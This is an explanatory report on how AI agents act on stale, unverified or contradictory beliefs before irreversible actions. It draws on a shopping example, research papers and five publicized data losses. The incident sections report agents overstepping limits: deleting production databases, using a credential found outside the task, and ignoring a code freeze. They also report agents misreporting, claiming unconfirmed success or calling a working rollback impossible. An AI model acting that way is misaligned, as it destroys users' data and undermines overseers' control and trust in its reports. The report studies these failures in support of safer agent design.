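# Stale and contradictory beliefs in AI agents before irreversible actions

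## What agents believe about their surroundings and how those beliefs go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal by repeatedly observing its surroundings, choosing an action and carrying it out through tools. Ordinary software called a harness supplies the model's observations, runs its actions and can block them. People now use agents to fill in web forms, operate desktop programs, edit code and administer cloud servers. Each action depends on beliefs, which are claims about the surroundings that must be true for the action to make sense. For example, an agent may believe that a folder holds only temporary files or that a server is the test server. A false belief usually just wastes a step if the action is harmless, but it does lasting damage if the action can't be undone. Agents have already destroyed real data this way.

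Suppose a shopper accidentally buys the same desk lamp twice, in orders 4417 and 4418, and asks an agent to cancel the duplicate. The shopper wants exactly one lamp to arrive. The agent plans to keep 4417 and cancel 4418. That plan has preconditions, facts that must hold for the action to be correct and safe. The two orders must be for the same purchase, 4417 must still be on its way, and the shop must be willing to cancel 4418 without a charge. The agent can press the Cancel button without knowing whether these preconditions hold.

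### The loop and what an agent can see

Browser, desktop and command-line agents all run the same loop. The harness sends the model the task and an observation, the model replies with an action, the harness runs it, and the result becomes the next observation. The three kinds of agent differ in what an observation contains.

A browser agent usually has two partial views of a page. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the documentation for the browser interface to the company's Claude models, describes both in detail. One is the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's links, buttons and fields, in which the harness tags each element with a reference such as "ref_2". The other is a screenshot, on which the model points by pixel coordinates. By default, reading the tree returns only what is visible in the window, and the harness is supposed to cap the output at 50,000 characters. Interfaces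 drawn as graphics often have no useful entry in the tree. In the shop, an agent that reads the top of the orders page learns about orders 4417 and 4418 but not about those further down.

References and coordinates also fail differently. In the browser-automation tool Playwright, a reference works until the page changes. After that, the tool returns an error and suggests a new snapshot, according to Playwright's *Snapshots*. Anthropic's interface cannot detect stale references, so the harness has to. Anthropic also warns developers not to renumber references they have already given the model, because it may still be using the old numbers. A pixel coordinate never expires, so the click lands on whatever is there.

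Desktop agents work from screenshots and coordinates alone. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes how the model can plan a short batch of actions from one screenshot, such as a click followed by typing. The model must therefore choose the second action by predicting what the first will do. The harness runs the actions in order and stops at the first failure. For most actions it need only reply "OK", which confirms that the action was sent but not that it had the intended effect.

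A command-line agent sees its surroundings as text. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that OpenAI's coding agent appends each command's output to the prompt before querying the model again, and replaces the history with a shorter version once the history grows too long. The prompt can therefore contain both a directory listing from forty steps ago and one from a second ago. Anthropic's equivalent, Claude Code, adds a note when a file that the model read earlier changes on disk. But according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, when the user switches to another branch (a parallel version of the code), the files change but the conversation history does not.

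Stored notes last longest because they carry over between sessions. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of three command-line agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), found that in all three, text the agent writes to a memory file becomes model input in the next session. It also reports that deleting the file does not remove the note, because the session transcript already holds a copy. The shopping agent might have noted last month that the shop cancels orders free of charge for 24 hours. That note could be wrong today even if nobody tampered with it. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) argues about coding agents that a record can be invalid even when its source is trustworthy. In the shopping case, the policy may have changed, or the agent may be applying one shop's rule to another. In the paper's example, an agent has a stored record that a code branch is unprotected.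 The branch has since become protected, and the agent proposes to overwrite its history by force.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested browser agents on pages that change. They write *s* for the true state of the surroundings and *o* = *O*(*s*) for the observation that the state produces. Two different states can produce the same observation because *O* discards information. If the orders page lists only product names and prices, it looks the same whether order 4418 is going to the shopper's own address or to somebody else's.

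### Four false beliefs about one order

That hidden address is enough to cause the first kind of failure, an unverified belief, which is a belief the agent never checked against an observation. Order 4418 is a present for the shopper's sister, and the real duplicate is an older order further down the page. The agent sees two identical lamps at the same price and assumes that 4418, the newer order, is the duplicate. Rereading the list would not help because it does not show addresses, so the agent has to open the order.

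An agent can also hold unverified beliefs about its own actions. Anthropic tells developers that Claude "sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded" without checking the result, and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot after every step. In the shop, the agent presses Cancel, receives an "OK" from the harness and reports success to the shopper, but the cancellation is still pending because the site has opened a dialog that requires a reason.

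A stale belief was true when the agent formed it but has since become false. Suppose the agent has opened both orders and confirmed that they are the same purchase and that both are active. While the model is working out its next step, the shopper's partner notices the double order and cancels 4417. The agent then cancels 4418, and no lamp arrives, even though the agent's reasoning was sound and its evidence was good when gathered.

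Some harnesses detect when an agent's belief about a file is out of date. *Ring-0 by Default* tested three agents by having another party edit a file between the agent's read and its write. Claude Code's writing tool rejected the outdated write, but the equivalent tools in the other two agents overwrote the other party's edit, as did plain shell commands under all three. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In all 99 valid runs with real models, the edit survived because the model reread the file or only added to the end of it, but models are not guaranteed to reread a file before writing to it.

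In a variant of this case, the page reloads after the partner cancels 4417, and the agent receives an observation that marks 4417 as "Cancelled". The agent still reasons as if both orders were active, and it cancels 4418. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in simulated households, where an agent looking at a table with a knife on it reasons that it still needs to find a knife. This differs from a stale belief because the agent had already received the new evidence when it acted. A fresh observation would have prevented the error when the agent's evidence was out of date, but it does not help an agent that already has that observation and does not use it.

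Two of an agent's beliefs can also contradict each other. Early in the task, the agent writes that 4418 is the duplicate because it came second. Twenty steps later, after comparing delivery dates, it writes that 4417 is the duplicate because it would arrive later. Both sentences stay in the history. If the agent cancels 4418 for the first reason and 4417 for the second, the shopper again gets no lamp. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) formally defines this kind of inconsistency for a guessing game in which a model secretly picks an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. The model is inconsistent when two of its answers cannot both be true of any object. By that definition, an observer can detect the agent's contradiction from the transcript alone.

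Ignored evidence and contradictory claims both count as incoherent beliefs, because in each case the agent already holds material that rules its belief out.

### Binding and the check-to-use race

Stale beliefs do some of their worst damage through the way an action picks out its target. An agent's instruction to click at a certain point, or to press the button tagged "ref_2", means something only when the harness carries it out on a live page. Jiang and colleagues write Bind(*a*, *s*) for the binding of an action *a* in state *s*, "the concrete element or value" that the action refers to in that state. Let *s*_c be the state at check time, when the harness captured the observation, and *s*_u the state at use time, when the action reaches the page. A check-to-use race occurs when

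Bind(*a*, *s*_c) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*_u).

The published condition also requires *s*_c ≠ *s*_u, but this is redundant because the same action in the same state has the same binding. Security engineers call this race TOCTOU, "time of check to time of use". It comes from operating systems, where a program could check a file's permissions by its path and then open the same path after an attacker had pointed it at a different file.

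Suppose the shop's page lists the newest order first. When the harness takes the screenshot, order 4418 is in the top row, and the model decides to click the Cancel button there. Before the click lands, the partner buys a kettle. This new order, 4419, takes the top row and pushes 4418 down, so the agent's click cancels the kettle. A click by element reference would have been safer, because a well-built harness either still finds the button for 4418 or reports an error. However, Jiang and colleagues point out that page changes can also redirect element-based actions, for instance when identifiers change.

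The binding can also be a value. Suppose the button reads "Cancel 4418, refund $40" and the agent decides to accept a refund of $40. While the model reasons, the warehouse packs the lamp and the shop starts to deduct a $12 handling fee. The button has not moved and still belongs to 4418, but clicking it now means accepting $28. Jiang and colleagues describe an agent that approves a purchase because the price is below the user's limit, then confirms it after the price has refreshed. A harness that compares only the button's position and identity would let both actions through.

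The condition does not cover every stale belief. When the partner cancelled 4417, the binding of "cancel order 4418" stayed the same, but the precondition that the other lamp was still coming became false. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader test. It gives each action *a* a validity *v*(*a*, *s*) of 1 or 0 on a given screen *s*, and calls an action stale if it was valid on the screen the model saw but invalid on the screen the action reached. That definition can cover preconditions as well as targets. But *s* is only the screen, and a cancellation made on a phone may not appear on an open page until somebody reloads it. The state that matters to the shopper includes the shop's database, so even perfect monitoring of the screen could miss the change.

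### Why nobody can simply look up what an agent believes

A conventional order-handling program would keep the status of order 4417 in a variable that a programmer could read, date and correct, but a language model has no such variable. In Bolin's account of Codex, every request is stateless, so the harness resends the history each time and the model has to infer the current state from it. In planning under partial observation, an agent carries a belief state, which is a probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed so far. *Belief Memory* (2026) cites 1998 work by Kaelbling and colleagues for this idea. Most language-model agents keep no such distribution, and Wang and colleagues note that the usual design leaves the model to infer its belief from the history without representing it. Even a written note that "both orders are active" is only more text, and the agent's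 next action may not follow it.

An observer therefore has to infer the belief, and the most obvious evidence is what the model says when asked. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested such statements in medical diagnosis. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. The decision helped predict the true diagnosis even after accounting for the stated probability, so the models had used information that their statements left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

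Probes go a step further. Wang and colleagues append a yes-or-no question to the agent's history and read the scores ℓ that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its first word. Some questions invite a "yes" whatever has happened, so they subtract the same difference measured with an empty history. For a history *h* and a question *q*, the probed belief is

β(*h*, *q*) = [ℓ_yes(*h*, *q*) − ℓ_no(*h*, *q*)] − [ℓ_yes(∅, *q*) − ℓ_no(∅, *q*)].

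For the question "Is order 4417 still active?", a positive value means the model leans toward yes. Asking it before and after the page reloads would show whether the word "Cancelled" changed the value.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple linear predictors to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the internal activations of three open-weight models playing games. In four of five comparisons, the predictors did better than the models' own answers to the same question. The models also did not reliably turn better information into better play. Acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. Because the researchers trained the predictors on the correct answers, a successful predictor shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. The models were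 also fairly small, at 70 billion parameters or fewer.

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, the model's degree of belief, could explain all of a model's responses to a case. They gave each model 16 questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in each of three domains. With highly capable models, a number inferred from some of the responses ranked the others correctly 80 to 95% of the time, and with weaker models it did much worse. So "belief" is a fair description of what capable models have, at least for one-off judgments about a single yes-or-no unknown. That description is harder to justify for an agent forty steps into a task. Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs shift while a model reasons, so a belief measured at the start may not be the one the model acts on.

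An agent's actions are the remaining evidence of what it believes, and the most direct evidence for safety purposes. Peng and colleagues call a stored record decision-critical if changing or removing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the action that the agent proposes. The same test can be applied to the lamp example by editing the history to show 4417 as cancelled and running the step again. If the agent still proposes to cancel 4418, its action does not depend on the status of 4417, even if it wrote that it had checked. The test needs more than one run because a model's output varies from one sample to the next.

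### What makes an action irreversible

Whether the click that cancels 4418 is reversible depends on its effects and on the recovery mechanisms available to whoever is acting. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' tool calls into five classes according to what can be restored or compensated under those conditions. Deleting a file is reversible for an administrator who has last night's backup, but not for a user who cannot reach it. The classification assumes the backup exists, and whoever deploys the agent has to supply it.

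An action is irreversible when nobody can undo its effects with the means available, or can do so only at a cost the user would not accept. The available means can change over time. If the shop reinstates cancelled orders only within half an hour, a cancellation becomes irreversible after that. Cost matters when the shopper can buy the lamp again, but only for $55 instead of $40 and a week too late for a birthday. *Revisable by Design* (2026) ranks actions by this cost. Undoing an action that changed nothing costs nothing, and undoing one with an exact inverse typically costs little. Where only compensation is possible, there is always some cost, and some actions cannot be compensated for at all. Once an action has run, a better model or prompt cannot reduce the cost of undoing it. Only different tools could, such as a shop interface with a "reinstate" function. The ranking does not determine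 how much cost a user will accept, since an extra $15 may be nothing to one shopper and too much for another. *Can You Undo It?* stresses that compensation can also come too late, because an action may do serious harm before anyone compensates for it.

An agent can be wrong about whether an action can be undone. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so that the user can rewind. According to Anthropic, the rewind does not track files changed by shell commands and cannot cover databases, deployments or other remote systems. An agent that deletes a file with a shell command, believing that the rewind can restore it, is therefore mistaken. Even when an undo works, the action's consequences may remain. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that reverting a local file does not retract a published release, and therefore recommends that designers describe an undo by its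 consequences as well as by the command. In *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, the rollback screen marks every effect that the system cannot compensate for automatically, to avoid a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

The shopping agent could be wrong about reversibility in the same ways it was wrong about the orders. It might never open the page on reinstatement, or the half hour might run out while the model is still reasoning. It might click through a dialog that reads "This cannot be undone". Wrongly believing that an action is reversible is worse than most mistakes, because an agent or harness that treats an action as reversible has little reason to check anything else before going ahead.

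## Data losses caused by unchecked beliefs

Between July 2025 and September 2026, users publicly described at least five data losses in which an agent took a destructive step because of a false belief. In each case, a read-only command could have shown beforehand that the belief was false. Most of the evidence comes from the people who lost the data, and its quality varies a lot between incidents.

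### Unverified beliefs about what a command would destroy

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to the company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and then deleted the volume with a single request to Railway. The volume held the production database, the live data that customers depended on.

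The agent falsely believed that the deletion would affect only staging. The request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, which didn't indicate the environment it served. The agent could have queried Railway to find which services and environments used that volume. It could also have stopped and reported the mismatch, since nobody had asked it to delete anything.

Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the missing data, as Crane confirmed in a post on 27 April, three days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware reproduces the post in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

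In September 2026 a developer lost far more files because of the same kind of belief. The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*. The developer asked Claude Code to refresh a mirror, a second copy of a live project. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The new script followed them and deleted the live project's files. It ran for 103 seconds and logged 55,550 deletions. Of those files, 7,332 belonged to the mirror, and by the developer's count the other 48,218 were live.

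The agent's script treated everything under the mirror's folder as part of the mirror. The Windows command `dir /AL /S`, which lists every link below a folder, would have shown the junctions. A simple dry run might not have helped, because a file reached through a junction has a path that begins with the mirror's name, and a printout of the files to delete would have looked correct. The check has to find the links or work out where each path ends.

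The deletion also damaged the folder where the version-control system Git stored the project's history, and the developer had no current copy on a remote server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes that history as unrecoverable. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the developer's account of how much was lost.

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, and had it move files into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* entry, the command to create the folder failed, the agent carried on as if it had worked, and the moves overwrote all but one of the files. This can happen because Windows treats a move to a nonexistent folder as a renaming. Each file takes the name meant for the folder and replaces the file before it, until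 only the last is left. Gupta's attempts to reverse the moves failed. Listing the destination just before or after the first move would have exposed the mistake while at most one file was in the wrong place.

It is less clear whether the agent had any warning. In the message that readers quoted from Gupta's post, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, the agent wrote that the folder command "likely failed silently". If so, the agent believed the command had worked without checking. But if the command returned an error, the agent had evidence that it had failed and ignored it.

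### A belief that the agent itself made stale

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data courses. Its course platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. He managed the servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform keeps a state file that records which real resources it manages. If the state file is missing, Terraform plans as though nothing exists yet.

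In February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move another website to the same Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. His timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* describes two separate mistakes. The first happened because his new laptop didn't have Terraform's state file. Terraform started creating a second set of servers, and Grigorev stopped it when he noticed the long list of new resources. Some duplicates already existed by then, so he asked the agent to find them with Amazon's command-line tool and delete only those.

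While the agent worked, Grigorev fetched the old Terraform folder from his previous computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the production platform. Grigorev did not notice. The agent then said it would switch to `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, found this logical and let it run. The command deleted the database, the private network, the load balancers and the rest of the production system.

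The agent relied on the belief that Terraform's state covered only the duplicates. That was roughly true until the agent swapped the state files, which made its own belief stale. `terraform destroy` reads its targets from the state file when it runs, so the targets changed with the file even though the command stayed the same. Two read-only commands could have shown the problem. `terraform state list` prints the resources that Terraform currently manages, and `terraform plan -destroy` prints what a destroy would remove. The production database would have been hard to miss in either list.

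This case is also close to ignored evidence, because the agent's own history included the step where it replaced the file. We don't know what the agent understood about the old file's contents. A harness could require a new check whenever the agent changes something that an earlier check relied on, even if the agent doesn't notice the connection.

The deletion also removed the database snapshots that Grigorev could see in his Amazon console. He paid for a higher support tier, and Amazon's staff found another snapshot that the console did not show. They used it to restore the database 24 hours after the deletion. The restored table of course answers alone had 1,943,200 rows.

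### An instruction the agent already had

Replit sells an agent that builds and hosts web applications from a chat. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with it and had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing without permission. But the agent ran a command that changed the structure of the live database, and the records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies disappeared. When Lemkin asked why, the agent wrote that it had seen queries come back empty and had panicked.

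If that explanation is right, the agent took an empty query result to mean that the database held nothing worth protecting. Counting the rows in the production tables would have tested that belief. The command also required that Lemkin currently allowed changes. The agent did not need to test this, because the freeze instruction ruling it out was already in the conversation. Of the five incidents, this is the clearest example of an agent acting against evidence it had already received.

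The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. A user who believes a false claim like this may give up on data that still exists.

None of the five clearly involves two contradictory beliefs, and none involves an outside change between the agent's observation and its action, like the kettle order in the shopping example. This is only weak evidence that such races are rare, because they are much harder to recognise afterwards than a deletion aimed at the wrong volume. To recognise a race, the victim needs to know when the agent looked, when the surroundings changed and when the action took effect, and a chat transcript may record none of these times precisely.

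### Permissions, credentials and backups

Each of these losses required a false belief, but other factors determined how much damage it could do. In the PocketOS case, the token mattered at least as much as the belief. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete production volumes anywhere in the account. Crane writes that Railway offers no way to restrict a token. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's setup did not make the right choice obvious.

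Abdelwahab and Crane are partly discussing different limits. Railway's workspace and project tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where a token works, down to a single environment. Crane also wanted to limit what a token could do. A token confined to staging would have protected a production volume from this agent. But a token confined to production for managing domains might still have been able to delete the volume, unless Railway also restricted the token's operations. A token's label and original purpose are therefore poor guides to what it can do. Leaving a token out of an agent's instructions also doesn't ensure that the agent won't use it, since this agent found its token by searching the disk.

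Railway also had a delay that would have made the mistake harmless, but it covered only deletions made in the web dashboard, which most people used. Volumes deleted there stayed recoverable for 48 hours, while deletions through the API, which the agent used, took effect at once. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The delay protects against false beliefs that nobody thought to check for, because it works even if nobody notices the mistake before the deletion.

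The PocketOS recovery is a poor basis for assuming that a host can always get data back. Eleven days before that deletion, another Railway customer had lost a volume through the same interface. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee called such a deletion immediate and permanent. A later customer, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for the same recovery as PocketOS after running a command that deleted tables inside a database. The reply was that the cases were very different, because Railway's snapshot protected against the deletion of a volume, not against commands run inside the database. Whether the same data can be recovered could therefore depend on which command deleted it.

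Crane and Grigorev each expected their ordinary backups to survive, but in each case a single request removed the backups from view along with the original data. Abdelwahab says that PocketOS's backups only looked unavailable, but the customer could not use them either way. Grigorev now keeps copies that Terraform does not manage. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query on it. This tests the belief that a backup exists and works, which neither man had tested before he needed one.

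Grigorev had also put both projects into one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, against the agent's advice. With separate setups, a mistaken destroy command during the website's migration would have been much less likely to reach the course platform. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview about the loss, he takes responsibility for it and argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. The incidents mostly support him, since a list of forbidden commands would have had to cover a web request, a home-made cleanup script, an ordinary file move, a Terraform command and a change to a database's structure.

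It is harder to restrict an agent's access to files it might destroy when it needs those files for its work. SC Media UK reports that the developer with the Windows junctions had asked the agent to repair the project's software as well as rebuild the mirror. The repairs presumably required permission to change live files, while rebuilding the mirror required only permission to read them. A restriction set for the whole session would have had to allow the deletion, but one set for each job could have blocked it. Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox, which limits the files that commands can reach, does not run directly on Windows. An up-to-date remote backup would have been a simpler protection, allowing the developer to restore the files within an afternoon.

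Permissions can also hinder an agent from checking its beliefs. In the Gemini CLI case, the agent wrote that its environment prevented it from searching for the missing files outside the project directory. If that was accurate, the harness let the agent send files to a place it could not search. An agent should normally have read access to any location it can write to.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

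After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It listed the rules it had broken and wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying." Crane treats this as the agent's testimony about its own failure, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of some of the details because the chatbot had supplied them.

The Verge was right to be careful, because a language model asked "why did you do that?" cannot look up its earlier belief. It generates a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, which by then includes the disaster and an accusing question that were not there when the agent chose to act. The model would probably produce much the same apology whether it had assumed that the volume belonged to staging, confused two volumes or never considered the environment. The wording can also come from the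 prompt. The PocketOS confession opens with a quoted rule against guessing, followed by an admission that the agent had guessed.

Two of the five agents also got checkable facts wrong after the data loss. Gemini CLI told Gupta that his files had gone to "an unknown location", although the moves had overwritten nearly all of them. Replit's agent said a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked.

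Parts of the PocketOS agent's confession are still useful because a log can confirm them. The agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation or checked whether environments shared the volume. Anyone with the full record of its tool calls could verify both statements, but the record cannot confirm that the agent believed the volume was staging-only. That belief is the standard explanation of the incident. It is plausible because the agent was working in staging, but the public evidence for it is mostly the confession itself.

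An investigator with access to the original history could learn more by rerunning the step with one fact changed, as in Peng and colleagues' test. Here, they would add a line stating that the volume serves production and run the step many times. If the agent usually left the volume alone, the missing fact probably explains the deletion. If it still deleted the volume, better information about volumes would not have prevented the loss, and the builder should examine why the agent considered deletion an acceptable repair. The test requires the harness to save the model version and what the model received before the action, including the exact observations.

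### Why press reports cannot give a rate

News reports can't be used to calculate how often agents destroy data through false beliefs. A rate requires a count of failures and a count of opportunities, such as all the deletions that agents carried out in a month, and news reports supply neither. Large losses with a quotable apology are much more likely to become news than deletions that went safely because the agent listed the junctions first. Few people report a deletion that wasted ten minutes of their time.

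The count of failures is unreliable even for reported incidents. SC Media UK took its account of the Windows loss from TechRadar. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* took the story from a Reddit post that its author later deleted. A tally of articles would count this one developer's unconfirmed report several times. A tally can also be too low. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, presents Gupta's lost files and a security flaw that could let an attacker steal data as one event, although the two problems have different causes.

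Reports also omit details needed to classify the causes. Fortune (2026) attributed the DataTalks.Club loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop that caused the automation to misidentify what was safe to delete. By Grigorev's account, the missing state file led only to the duplicates, and the production system disappeared after the old file was restored. Terraform had a state file when it destroyed the platform, but it was the wrong one for the job. Someone working from the article would recommend never running Terraform without its state file, which is good advice but doesn't address the use of the wrong file.

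Such losses happen with different vendors' tools and have continued with newer models. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reported that an agent had mistaken a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes the loss of about 240 gigabytes, including a downloads folder that Windows had been set to keep on a different drive. These reports cannot show whether such losses are becoming more or less common per action, because the number of people running agents has also changed.

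## Deciding which actions need a check

One read-only command could have exposed the false belief behind each of those five losses. But most of an agent's actions are harmless, and checking before every one would make the agent slow and expensive. Developers have to decide which actions need a check by comparing the time and money it takes with the losses it is likely to prevent.

### What a check is worth

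Let *p* be the chance that the belief behind an action is false, *L* the loss if the agent acts on it anyway, *d* the chance that a check detects the error, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the builder pays *c* every time and still suffers the errors that the check misses, for an expected total of *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking is cheaper when

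*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a storage volume that it believes nobody uses. Such beliefs are false 2% of the time, and rebuilding the data would take 5,000 minutes, or about two working weeks. Looking up which services use the volume takes one minute and catches 90% of these false beliefs, so the check saves 0.02 × 0.9 × 5,000 = 90 minutes on average. If the agent is only renaming a file, and a mistake takes 5 minutes to fix, the same check saves 0.09 minutes, or about five seconds. That doesn't justify a one-minute check, but an automatic test that takes one second would still be worth running.

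With these values of *p* and *d*, a one-minute check saves time on average once the loss exceeds about 56 minutes. False alarms raise that threshold. If the check wrongly stops 10% of correct actions and each stop takes 20 minutes to sort out, the check takes about three minutes on average, and the loss has to exceed about 164 minutes.

Of the four quantities, *L* varies the most, from a few lost seconds to everything a company owns. The first step is therefore to sort actions by the loss they could cause. That loss depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action.

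### Sorting actions by how hard they are to undo

A useful way to sort actions is by what someone could restore afterward, who could do it, what it would take, and how long it would remain possible. The five classes in *Can You Undo It?* cover most of this, and each has a default policy for the agent.

| Class | What recovery takes | Default policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Act freely | Reading the orders page |
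| R1, restorable | The user puts back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance | Cancelling an order that the shopper can place again for a small fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person or an outside process has to help, or the effort has no clear limit | Ask every time | Deleting a volume that only the host's staff can restore |
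| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or makes up for it | Never act without explicit permission | Sending a confidential file to an outsider |

R1 requires a complete record of the earlier state, a user who can restore that state without help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Grigorev's database would not have qualified, because only Amazon's staff could reach the surviving snapshot. A class can also expire, as when the shop's half hour for reinstating orders runs out, so the harness has to track the time limit as well as the class.

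Other fields need different classes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses twelve. It classifies drafting a filing as fully reversible, releasing a payment as irreversible, and submitting a regulatory report as irreversible "with legal effect". It puts creating further agents at the top of the scale.

Finer classes of action don't necessarily reduce interruptions. *Can You Undo It?* replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks and found that a gate built on its classes would have interrupted them 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A crude rule that treated every write as risky would have interrupted them 1,895 times.

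### Lists of commands and labels on tools

The simplest way to sort actions automatically is a fixed list of forbidden commands. A list is fast, and an agent can't get an exception by arguing for one. But it matches the text of a command, and many different commands can usually perform the same operation. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, found that 69.0 to 98.6% of 1,709 lists from real projects did not fully block the operations they targeted, and that completing a list would take about 217 more commands on average.

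Longer lists would still miss cases where the danger depends on the state of the system. Deleting a folder called "mirror" is routine unless the folder contains links to the live project. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write into Claude Code's instruction file. By a classifier's estimate, Claude Code's built-in controls could cover only 16.6% of these rules, and the estimate from human labels was even lower. For example, a pattern that blocks named files can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that rule depends on what the files contain.

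A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a gap in it sends a harmless command for review instead of letting a harmful one run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design that starts with such a list. Tools that cannot change anything run without review, and so do edits inside the project folder, since the user can review them through version control. The exemption for edits depends on the belief that version control holds the earlier text, which is false for a file that nobody has committed yet.

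Labels leave the judgment to whoever wrote the tool. In the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, an author can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside its own system. A tool without hints counts as potentially destructive. However, many authors supply no hints, some harnesses don't apply the cautious defaults strictly, and a dishonest author can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only.

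None of the four hints covers whether anyone can reverse a change. *Can You Undo It?* compared the classes implied by the hints with its own labels for 481 tools, and 118 differed. For 61 of these, the difference determined whether the agent had to ask first. If it followed the hints instead of the labels, the agent would skip asking for 20 tools and ask for 41 more. The labels are drafts, so these differences are not proven errors. When one of the paper's authors reviewed 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, 75 kept the same class and 67 moved to a more severe one.

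Giving each tool a single label may be the wrong approach anyway. The same paper tested what happens to unsaved text when an agent closes a browser tab. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box when the tab reopened, Safari did not, and all three lost text from a rich-text editor, so no single label is correct for "close tab". Even a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading data, can call a function that changes data.

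### Models that judge each action in context

A model can read the request, the page and the proposed action together, so in principle it can tell a routine deletion from a disastrous one. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) is a large test of this ability. Trained annotators explored 193 real websites and labelled 4,939 actions as SAFE, LOW or HIGH risk. SAFE actions have no lasting effect, like typing a review without submitting it. LOW actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, like adding an item to a cart. HIGH actions have significant or irreversible consequences, like posting the review or deleting an account.

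Leading models of the time averaged less than 60% accuracy without special training, and most missed more than 40% of the HIGH actions. Models with extended reasoning were more accurate overall but tended to miss more HIGH actions. A small model that Zheng and colleagues trained on part of the data did much better, catching about 90% of HIGH actions on new websites of familiar kinds but only 67% on kinds of websites absent from its training. Models also raised false alarms because they relied on a button's wording. For instance, they marked "Checkout" as HIGH, although clicking it often just leads to another page.

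*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) suggests that a model that judges single actions well may still prevent few accidents. People labeled 324 desktop actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe, and the best model matched 79.9% of the labels. It did substantially worse on actions from tasks with a hidden hazard, such as an extra file that the obvious shortcut would overwrite. When that model reviewed an agent's actions during 45 such tasks, the agent completed 15 of them unsafely, compared with 17 without a reviewer.

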